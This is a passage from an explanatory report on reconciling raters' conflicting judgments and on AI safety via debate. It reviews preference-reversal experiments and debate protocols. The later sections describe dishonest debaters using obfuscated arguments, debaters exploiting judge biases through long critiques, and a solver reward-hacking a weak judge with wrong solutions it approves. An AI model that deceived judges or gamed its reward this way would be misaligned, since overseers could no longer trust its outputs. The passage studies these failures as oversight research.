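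The reversed rules had the same format and incentives as the axioms. Reversed transitivity, for example, picks C over A for someone who chose A over B and B over C. Participants who wanted to please the experimenters or save effort would have selected these rules too. About 85% of participants wanted a given axiom to choose for them, and only about 10% wanted a given reversed rule.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices among gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations of the axioms. People who had selected an axiom were no better at following it. They violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not selected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

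In the last stage, participants saw any rule they had broken beside the conflicting choices, with a neutral explanation of which choices would have followed the rule. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither. Either the original or the revised decisions could determine their pay, so they earned nothing extra for being consistent.

In 468 cases, participants' choices violated an axiom they had selected. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of these cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they either made both changes or made new choices that still violated the axiom. With the reversed rules, participants gave up the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices to fit it in only 20%. Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the axiom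 and their own choices, and conclude that violations are often mistakes.

The conflicts that people did not resolve are harder to interpret. Participants left 31% unresolved at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at their last, a difference that might be due to chance. But in another version of the experiment, where participants paid $1 to choose for themselves and had more conflicts to review, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, probably because many of them were tired. Developers who show a rater dozens of contradictions in a row should therefore not assume that the rater has reconsidered and endorsed every judgment left unchanged.

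### Two axioms out of six

The total of 47% hides large differences between the axioms, and stochastic dominance alone supplied 194 of the 468 violations.

| Axiom | Violations | Changed the choices | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict | Changed the choices to fit the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% |
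| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They also corrected the original statistical tests, which had treated several decisions by one person as if they came from different people. People revised their choices to fit an axiom significantly more often than to fit its reverse in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

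For the other four axioms, the lack of a difference does not always mean that people stood by their violations. They revised 79% of their violations of consistency, the highest rate of all. But so few people had selected the reverse of consistency that there were only seven violations of it for comparison, and Bayle and colleagues recommend a larger study. There was plenty of data on stochastic dominance, and people were more likely to revise their choices to fit the reversed rule than to fit the axiom.

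Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people in the United States that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. The pattern held, but the effect was much weaker. On average, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. About half of the online participants (51%) selected the reversed rule, so many were probably not reading carefully. The online figure of 21% may be a better guide than 71% for raters who work quickly and online.

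Bayle and colleagues examined 86 papers that cite Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and found that 55 use it as evidence that violations are mistakes or that people are willing to correct them.

### Complexity or rejection

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple axioms but fail to recognise violations of complex ones, even when given an explanation. Stochastic dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of gambles, which people struggle to evaluate. Consistency does not fit this account well, since it is arguably the simplest of the six axioms. The gambles also differed. In two of the three tests of transitivity, one gamble was clearly better than the others, so a violation was more likely to be a slip that people could easily spot.

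The rival explanation is that people understand some of the axioms and reject them. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices like the ones in which Savage had violated his own axiom. They then gave each person an argument for the opposite position. Most of those who had violated the axiom continued to do so.

Humphrey and Kruse repeated this test in 2024 with 147 people and real money. Participants who had violated the axiom read an argument for following it, and the rest read an argument for violating it. Then everyone chose again. Their experiments are one of the starting points for *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026).

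| | Followed the axiom afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it at first | 54 | 33 |
| Violated it at first | 32 | 28 |

More than half of the people who had violated the axiom accepted it after reading an argument for it, but more than a third of those who had followed it abandoned it after reading the opposite argument. As a result, the number of violators barely changed, from 60 to 61. A 2025 study by the same researchers also found that violations persist. Developers who show everyone only the argument for consistency might conclude that most violations are mistakes.

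Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study, which tested independence on 500 people, also suggests that complexity is not the whole explanation. Participants took a test of cognitive reflection, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. High scorers gave up the axiom more often than low scorers (30% of cases compared with 17%) and changed their choices to fit it less often (27% compared with 36%). The opposite would be expected if people rejected the axiom only because they failed to understand it. People who gave up the axiom also took longer to respond, 41 seconds compared with 28 for those who changed their choices. These are only correlations, but they suggest that hurried raters may change a particular judgment when, with more thought, they would have questioned the rule.

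### Cycles that people may want to keep

Herweg and colleagues tested whether people have reasons for violating four of the axioms. One possible reason is regret. Consider three gambles whose outcomes depend on the same random draw:

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out may choose Y over X, because X could leave them with €5 when Y would have paid €14. For the same reason, they may choose Z over Y, because Y could leave them with €3 instead of €9, and X over Z, because Z could leave them with €9 instead of €24. In a 1991 experiment with the same structure, 21 of 100 people chose in this cycle. As with the invented rater, each comparison brings a different concern to mind, and a person who sees the whole cycle could still think each choice was right.

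Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. They left out the reversed rules, which might have made the real axioms look better by comparison. They called the axioms "choice assistants" and displayed the gambles so that people could see what they might miss out on. Participants then reviewed all their choices relating to an axiom together, including consistent ones. In this design, initial support for the axioms averaged 61% and ranged from 83% for stochastic dominance to 40% for branch independence.

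The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the axiom, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting it and still violating it. Across 237 people and four axioms, about a quarter of the 948 cases clearly fit one of these groups, and roughly 70% of those were intentional. In most of the others, the person had never violated the axiom.

This seems to contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck, but much of the disagreement arises because the two studies included different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck included only people who had initially selected the axiom. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom.

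| Axiom | Intentional, all participants | Intentional, only those who first selected the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Both ways of counting skew the results. The restriction leaves out the people most likely to reject an axiom. Without it, the intentional group includes anyone who turned down the choice assistant at the start and then left everything unchanged, though such a person may agree with the axiom and prefer to make their own choices. In about 71% of the cases classed as intentional, the person had never selected the axiom.

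The invented rater has already accepted the rules that conflict, so the restricted figures are the closer comparison. They suggest that people who accept transitivity and then violate it are about as likely to drop the axiom as to correct their choices. Even by these figures, people give up transitivity much more often than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, where only 5% of violations led them to do so. The gambles and the way they are presented evidently make a large difference.

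### Repeated chances to reconsider

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, presenting the same choice in several ways without stating any axioms. For example, one screen showed a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and another showed the equivalent 25% chance directly. If a student chose differently on the two screens, the program displayed both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ.

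The main results come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs. The program also asked about pairs that were already consistent, and students changed only 1.9% of those, so being asked was not enough to make them change their answers. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. However, some students invested differently depending on whether they had earlier passed up a safe option, and the rate of this inconsistency stayed at about 14%.

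Cycles fell from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%. But the program responded to a cycle by asking students to rank the options, and any ranking removes the cycle. To keep a cycle, students had to tick a box refusing to rank, which they did for 160 of 591 cycles. The most common reason for refusing was that they did not know what they preferred. Before making any choices, more than half of the students had said they could imagine preferring one prize to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Most raters asked to rank TELL, DENY and DECLINE would likewise give a consistent answer, whether or not they had a settled view.

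The second session gives some evidence of how stable the revised answers were. The students' original choices matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time, and their revised choices matched 72.2%. Reconsideration slightly increased agreement between sessions, but it improved consistency within a session far more. A rater's judgments can therefore be consistent within each session and still change from one session to the next.

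When students explained their revisions, they said in 46% of cases that they had made a mistake, and in 38% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that deliberation helped students understand their own preferences, but it could equally mean that the questions created new preferences.

### Moral principles, order and choice blindness

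J1, J2 and J3 are moral rules, and people may treat those differently from axioms about gambles. In 2015 the psychologists Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel reported two experiments on how people respond to a counterexample to a moral principle they accept. Participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, then considered a dilemma in which the great majority judged it wrong to do what the principle required. Considering this one dilemma lowered their agreement with the principle, and the change lasted for several hours.

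In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people usually kept the general rule and changed the particular choice, but here the particular verdict prevailed. A rater who feels strongly that the assistant must not reveal the colleague's epilepsy might therefore lose confidence in J3 altogether, even in cases that have nothing to do with secrets. Developers would then need to ask the rater about ordinary questions to see how far the change had spread.

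The order in which people see the cases also affects their judgments. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that order affected the moral judgments of professional philosophers about as much as those of other people. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 study, the effect did not shrink when the researchers imposed a delay and encouraged participants to consider other versions of the case, and it was no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue.

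Even after reflection and training, how people reconcile conflicting judgments may still depend on how the conflict was presented. Developers can check for order effects by varying the order of presentation across raters, or across similar conflicts for the same rater.

Experiments on choice blindness raise doubts about the explanations people give for their judgments. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and secretly reversed two of the statements after they had responded. When participants went over their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first said.

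A rater's fluent defence of a reconciled judgment is therefore weak evidence that the rater held that view before or will hold it next week. Accurate records are also essential, because if the software mistakenly shows that a rater chose TELL over DECLINE, the rater may defend that choice and revise their other judgments to fit it.

### Reflection before training a reward model

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built reflection into the collection of training data. Their system, which used the language model GPT-3.5, talks with one person at a time:

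1. It shows the person a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour, and the person explains what is good or bad about each.
2. The language model suggests which features the person seems to be relying on, and others they might consider.
3. The person responds to these suggestions and can go back to revise the earlier feedback.
4. The system finds the new example whose classification it is least sure of and asks about that one.

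In the last step, uncertainty is 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities the model gives to two opposite judgments, such as "respectful" and "disrespectful". The uncertainty is 0.9 when the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and 0.1 when they are 95% and 5%. The finished reward model is the language model itself, which reads the whole conversation before judging new behaviour.

In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples near other agents behaved respectfully. The reward models were 68% accurate, averaged over the two kinds of behaviour, compared with 59% for a version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident, and accuracy was 65% with reflective dialogue and 53% without it. This second gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence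 interval from 4 to 27 points.

The dialogue was most useful when people disagreed and examples were scarce. In the first study, small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's own labels reached 59%, below the dialogue system, which had seen only four examples per person. In the second, networks of this kind reached 79%, far above the dialogue system.

Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Some of the improvement may therefore come from predicting opinions that the system had helped to form. Blair and colleagues also did not test for contradictions, but their second step could reveal one. For example, after reading the invented rater's comments on TELL and DENY, the system might suggest that honesty matters most to the rater, then ask whether it also matters that the user gets an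 answer. That would lead the rater to consider J3 alongside the other two rules.

### Which rule the rater would give up

We can't predict from any of these experiments what the invented rater would do. Most people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment revised their choices to satisfy transitivity, but a rater who does the same can break the cycle by changing any of the three comparisons. The moral experiments suggest that one vivid case can weaken a rule, but the colleague case could weaken J1, J2 or J3, depending on what the rater finds most troubling about it.

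Developers would have to ask the rater what to do about the conflict. They could show the rater the three rules and three replies, and allow the rater to drop a rule, limit it, change a comparison or leave everything as it is. They could vary the order in which they present the arguments for each rule, and include some sets of rules that do not conflict. A few weeks later they could ask again, perhaps about a colleague's pregnancy instead of epilepsy.

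If the rater limits J3 to questions that do not involve other people's secrets, and does so on both occasions regardless of the order of presentation, the developers have good evidence for training the assistant to decline. If the answer changes with the order, the rater has no settled view on this conflict, and more comparisons of the same kind will not produce one. The rater may also understand the conflict and still keep all three rules. The assistant then has to reply in a way the rater has not authorised, and the developers cannot present their choice of reply as the rater's own.

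## Showing raters the consequences through debate

Someone has to find a contradiction before they can show it to a rater. That is quick for J1, J2 and J3 but very slow for a hundred rules. In debate, two AI systems do the searching. They argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, and each can win by pointing out what the other has left out.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. It has five steps:

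1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training adjusts the debaters to win more often. One side's gain is the other's loss.

The two debaters can be copies of one model that plays against itself, as the strongest Go programs do in training. After training, the developers can stop after step 2 and use the system's answer. They hope it has learned to give answers that would win a debate.

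Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday, where one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of the arguments about climate, cost and flights. But if both debaters are strong and each has chosen its strongest arguments, the result of this exchange is evidence of how the other exchanges would have ended.

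The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and first tested it on images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it did not.

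### Proving that the rules conflict

Suppose the developers set up a debate, with the invented rater as judge, on whether an assistant can always keep J1, J2 and J3. The first debater answers no and describes the colleague case. The second answers yes, so it has to name a reply that keeps all three rules, and it names DECLINE. The first debater points out that DECLINE leaves a direct question unanswered, which J3 forbids.

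The second debater could instead have had the assistant say that it doesn't know, but the assistant does know, so this breaks J1. It could also have suggested remarking that many people have health problems, which is true and discreet but doesn't answer the question. Whatever reply the second debater names, the first can identify the rule it breaks in one sentence, and the rater can check that sentence against the rule.

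The second debater might also stretch the meaning of a word, for example by insisting that a polite refusal is a kind of answer. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguity this way. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which the developers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. If the copy says that a refusal counts as an answer, the first debater can ask what J3 would still forbid.

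The logical form of this question suits debate. The first debater claims that there is a situation in which every reply breaks a rule, so the first debater picks the situation, the second picks a reply, and the rater has to check only that reply in that situation. If the rater had accepted only J1 and J2, the second debater could have won by naming DECLINE. The difficult part of finding the contradiction is thinking of the colleague case, and the first debater does that for the rater.

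### Choosing which rule to give up

Now suppose the developers ask which reply the assistant should give. Neither debater can prove its answer, because dropping any one of the three rules resolves the conflict. They can only bring up things the rater may not have considered. The debater arguing for DECLINE can describe people who lost their jobs after a diagnosis leaked, and the one arguing for TELL can describe a colleague having a seizure next to someone who doesn't know what to do. Both points are relevant. Because order affects people's moral judgments, the verdict may depend on which point the rater hears first, as well as on which debater argues better.

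The rules of the debate can also determine the result. Suppose the arguments have no effect, and the rater picks winners at the same rates as in the original comparisons. If one debater has to state its answer first, the other can always choose a reply that usually beats that answer.

| First debater's answer | Second debater's best answer | How often the second debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| TELL | DECLINE | 80% |
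| DENY | TELL | 90% |
| DECLINE | DENY | 70% |

The first debater does best by choosing DECLINE, and the second then chooses DENY. A model that plays both roles would learn to refuse when it goes first and to lie when it goes second.

Irving and colleagues expected that turn order might favour one side, and suggested that the debaters could move simultaneously or debate twice with their roles exchanged. If the debaters state their answers simultaneously and the arguments still have no effect, they are playing the same game as in Nash learning, so each would argue for the lie a third of the time. These remedies give both debaters an equal chance without settling the rater's view.

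Debate can therefore answer the second question only if the arguments remove the cycle from the rater's verdicts. Developers can check this by asking the rater's opinion after each statement, as Irving and colleagues recommend. If every new statement still reverses the rater's opinion at the end of the debate, the debate has not worked.

Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. In the colleague case, a debater could answer that the rater's judgments don't settle the matter, and defend this by showing that giving up any one rule is enough. That may be the most accurate answer available. But if judges accept such answers too easily, debaters will learn to give them to every hard question.

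### What the reward model learns from the verdicts

Human judges don't have time to read every debate that training requires, so Irving and colleagues propose training a reward model to predict the judges' verdicts. Its input includes the debaters' arguments, which an ordinary reward model isn't given, so it learns which answer judges prefer after hearing them.

Suppose a series of debates leads the rater to make an exception to J3 for other people's secrets. The rater now chooses DECLINE over DENY seven times in ten instead of three, and the other rates stay the same. Across thirty verdicts, DECLINE wins 15 times, TELL 11 times and DENY 4 times. DECLINE's best-fitting score is about 0.62 higher than TELL's, so with τ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the assistant declines more than 99% of the time.

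If the debates had instead led the rater to make an exception to J2, the rater might have started choosing TELL over DECLINE eight times in ten. TELL would then have the highest score, and the assistant would almost always disclose the epilepsy. The verdicts contain no cycles in either case, so developers can't tell from them that other debates could have led to the opposite policy. To find out, developers would have to hold several debates on the same question with the arguments in different orders.

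They also have to decide what to do with the rater's earlier comparisons. If they simply add the new verdicts to the old data, the rater will have chosen DENY over DECLINE in ten of twenty comparisons, seven old and three new. The reward model would then learn from an even split, which matches neither the rater's first view nor the revised one.

### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check one AI system's answer and the evidence it provides can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues prove that debate lets the judge handle problems in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class. It contains every problem that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

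To see how a judge can settle such large questions, suppose a debater has to state how many prime numbers there are below a trillion and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater then divides that half in the same way. After about forty steps, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

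The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge is a fixed procedure that gives the right verdict on the final, simple question. Real judges may get that question wrong, for example because of belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because they already agree with its conclusion.

When the rater has to choose which rule to give up, the assumption about the judge fails for a different reason. In the theorem, the final question has one correct verdict, regardless of how the debaters got there. If the rater's choice between TELL and DECLINE depends on the order of the arguments, the rater is not the kind of judge the theorem requires, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the winning answer to be right.

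### Arguments too long for anyone to find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can take advantage of this with what they call an obfuscated argument. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller primes. An honest debater can show that it has prime factors by applying a standard test and proving that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and offers an argument in two steps:

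1. There is no prime factor smaller than X.
2. There is no prime factor larger than X.

At least one step is false, but the honest debater cannot say which without knowing something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. It can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof, so the judge cannot tell the two sides apart.

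Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example. But they also constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws. This is possible if the argument is short, or if it would take many mistakes to make the conclusion false.

The proof that J1, J2 and J3 conflict is short enough to pass this test, but a proof that a long list of rules never conflicts may not be. If a debater uses thousands of smaller claims to argue that a hundred rules never conflict, its opponent may have good reason to think there is a conflict but not know where it is.

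*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) moves the burden of finding an error from the prover's opponent to the prover. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then say that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can locate an error, the estimator wins. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give both steps a low probability, and a prover that doesn't know the factors could not show that either probability was wrong.

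Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. But an honest prover can also lose unless its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not have a large effect on the conclusion. The original definition of stability contained a mistake that affected the main theorem, and three of the researchers later found and corrected it.

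This protocol may be hard to use in training. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that the trained players exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that gave no useful information, instead of learning the strategies the theory predicts.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater again divides its claim into smaller ones. The second can either choose one of them to debate further or win by showing that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors.

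Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a topic are sound and support it, and the first debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the first debater must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. A random check of the papers counted as support will then find a wrongly counted one at least a quarter of the time, because (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If the first debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the majority. The second debater might then have to check all 50 papers to find it, so the protocol lets the second debater reject the argument as too sensitive.

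Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 when two thirds of the papers support the claim. If the first debater is lying, the second has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim at each level of the debate. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the second debater has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie in each debate, and a chance above 99% of catching it at least once in 300 debates. A full check would cover 99³ claims, or almost a million.

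Unlike the guarantee for prover–estimator debate, this one holds for each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about human judgment.

The protocol makes it easier to prove that the rater's rules conflict than to prove that they are consistent. The proof that J1, J2 and J3 clash requires four claims: TELL breaks J2, DENY breaks J1, DECLINE breaks J3, and there is no other kind of reply. When every claim has to be true, ρ is the number of claims, so here it is 4. An argument that every group of three among a hundred rules is compatible, with one claim per group, has a ρ of 161,700. The second debater could reject it as too sensitive even if it were correct. A debater that loses this way has failed to prove that the rules are consistent, but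 the loss does not show that they conflict.

### Whether debate corrects people's judgments

The largest recent experiment with human judges tested whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited about 690 people online and asked them about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. They analysed the 507 responses that remained after exclusions. Each person first chose between a true and a false statement about the topic in general, then between two statements about a specific aspect of it. About half started with the false general belief. Most participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one of the specific statements.

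For comparison, one group talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements. Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim that the debaters had not discussed.

| What people experienced | Number of people | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate about the claim | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
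| Debate about a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Among people who saw a debate about the claim itself, 21% switched from the false statement to the true one and 4% switched the other way. Those who started with the false general belief improved most, with the share choosing the true statement rising from 20% to 44%. People who heard from a single adviser switched in each direction about equally often, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started about ten points below the adviser group, and its final accuracy of 57.6% is modest given that guessing would give 50%.

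The figures for related claims are evidence about whether people carry a correction through to its implications. Suppose someone believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A debate convinces them that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that this constrained an existing market. They should also infer that an accident in 2000 could have involved a commercial supersonic flight. If they don't, they have replaced one false belief but kept others that conflict with the new one, so the debate has created a new hidden contradiction.

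After the debate, people judged related claims with 58.4% accuracy, nearly the same as for claims that the debaters had discussed. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit extends to related claims, but the experiment leaves this open. The accuracy was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), and because people answered different questions before and after the debate, the increase from 50.6% doesn't show that individuals changed their minds.

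The same uncertainty applies to the invented rater. After a debate about the colleague's epilepsy, the rater might make an exception to J3 for medical secrets but still insist that the assistant answer a direct question about another colleague's pregnancy. Developers would notice only if they asked the rater about cases the debate did not mention.

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues also put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and combined their answers, giving more weight to the more confident members. The accuracy of these groups rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. In a separate part of the study, people discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate. The discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. More confident answers were also more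 accurate. Among all the people who judged the claim they had read about, 61.3% of answers after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75.

### When the judge is an AI model

Developers often use an AI model as the judge because it is cheaper than a person. Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with several such models, with mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so the stronger ones had less to learn from a debate than people did.

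In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps. A strong model proposed solutions to 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, and a second copy of the model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer defended its solutions without a critic.

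They measured the judge's performance with a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
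| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said without checking it. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems and described the pattern as a capability threshold that the judge has to reach.

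If the same condition holds for people, debate will help the invented rater only if a debater is better than the rater at noticing conflicts and the rater checks the debater's claims. A rater who accepts that J1, J2 and J3 conflict without trying the three replies would accept a false claim of conflict just as readily.

Those experiments used debate to judge answers but did not train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did train debaters, to test whether debate prevents reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task better. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

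The judge assessed each solution eight times. If it approved the solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues compared training with and without a critic, using the correct answers only to measure the results. As a benchmark, they also trained a version whose reward depended on the correct answers.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
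|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the correct answers. The larger benefit came later in training. Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the solver was learning to produce wrong solutions that the judge would approve. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak, which matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

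### Debates about values

All these experiments used questions with known answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explains that researchers prefer such questions because they can't measure whether debate led to the right answer if nobody knows it. Even *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which studied disputed claims about Covid-19 and climate change, required claims that could be checked against reliable sources.

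Carro and colleagues report that debate experiments rely mostly on such questions. The one exception they cite is their own 2025 study, which used subjective questions but measured how persuasive the debaters were, not whether the judges' verdicts improved. They add that changing someone's mind about a subjective question doesn't show that the new judgment is better. So there is hardly any direct evidence on whether debate would help a rater choose between J1, J2 and J3. Irving and colleagues themselves point out that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

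Researchers can test some effects of debate even on questions they cannot fully answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes debates about whether to interview a job applicant. Researchers may not know who deserves an interview, but most people would agree that the decision should not depend on whether the applicant's name sounds Black or white. Researchers could therefore measure whether debate reduces the name's effect on the decision.

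When raters hold conflicting rules, it is easier to test how well they recognize the conflict than how well they choose which rule to give up. Researchers could assemble some sets of rules that conflict and some that don't, and measure how often raters identify them correctly after a debate. To test the choice, they could vary the order of the arguments and have the debaters exchange sides. If raters then gave up a different rule, the way the debate was conducted would have influenced their choice.

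### Debaters that exploit the judge

Because the judge's verdict is the only reward, debaters learn whatever wins, which may include playing on the judge's biases. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares debate to an amplifier. Debate can help judges reach better verdicts than they would alone if they correct a bias once someone points it out, but it may lead to worse verdicts if they are glad to hear the bias confirmed.

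Carro and colleagues saw something similar in AI judges instructed to hold either a true or a false general belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised the accuracy of judges with the true belief from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered the accuracy of those with the false belief from 10.9% to 3.9%.

In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but it also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

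Irving and colleagues rely first on the opponent, which can win by exposing an attempt at manipulation. Keeping statements short also makes it harder to manipulate a judge before the opponent can respond. They suggest several ways to improve the judging as well:

- Developers can select people who judge well, train them, or give them better instructions.
- They can identify the kinds of question that people judge badly and avoid relying on debate for those.
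- They can take a majority vote among several judges.

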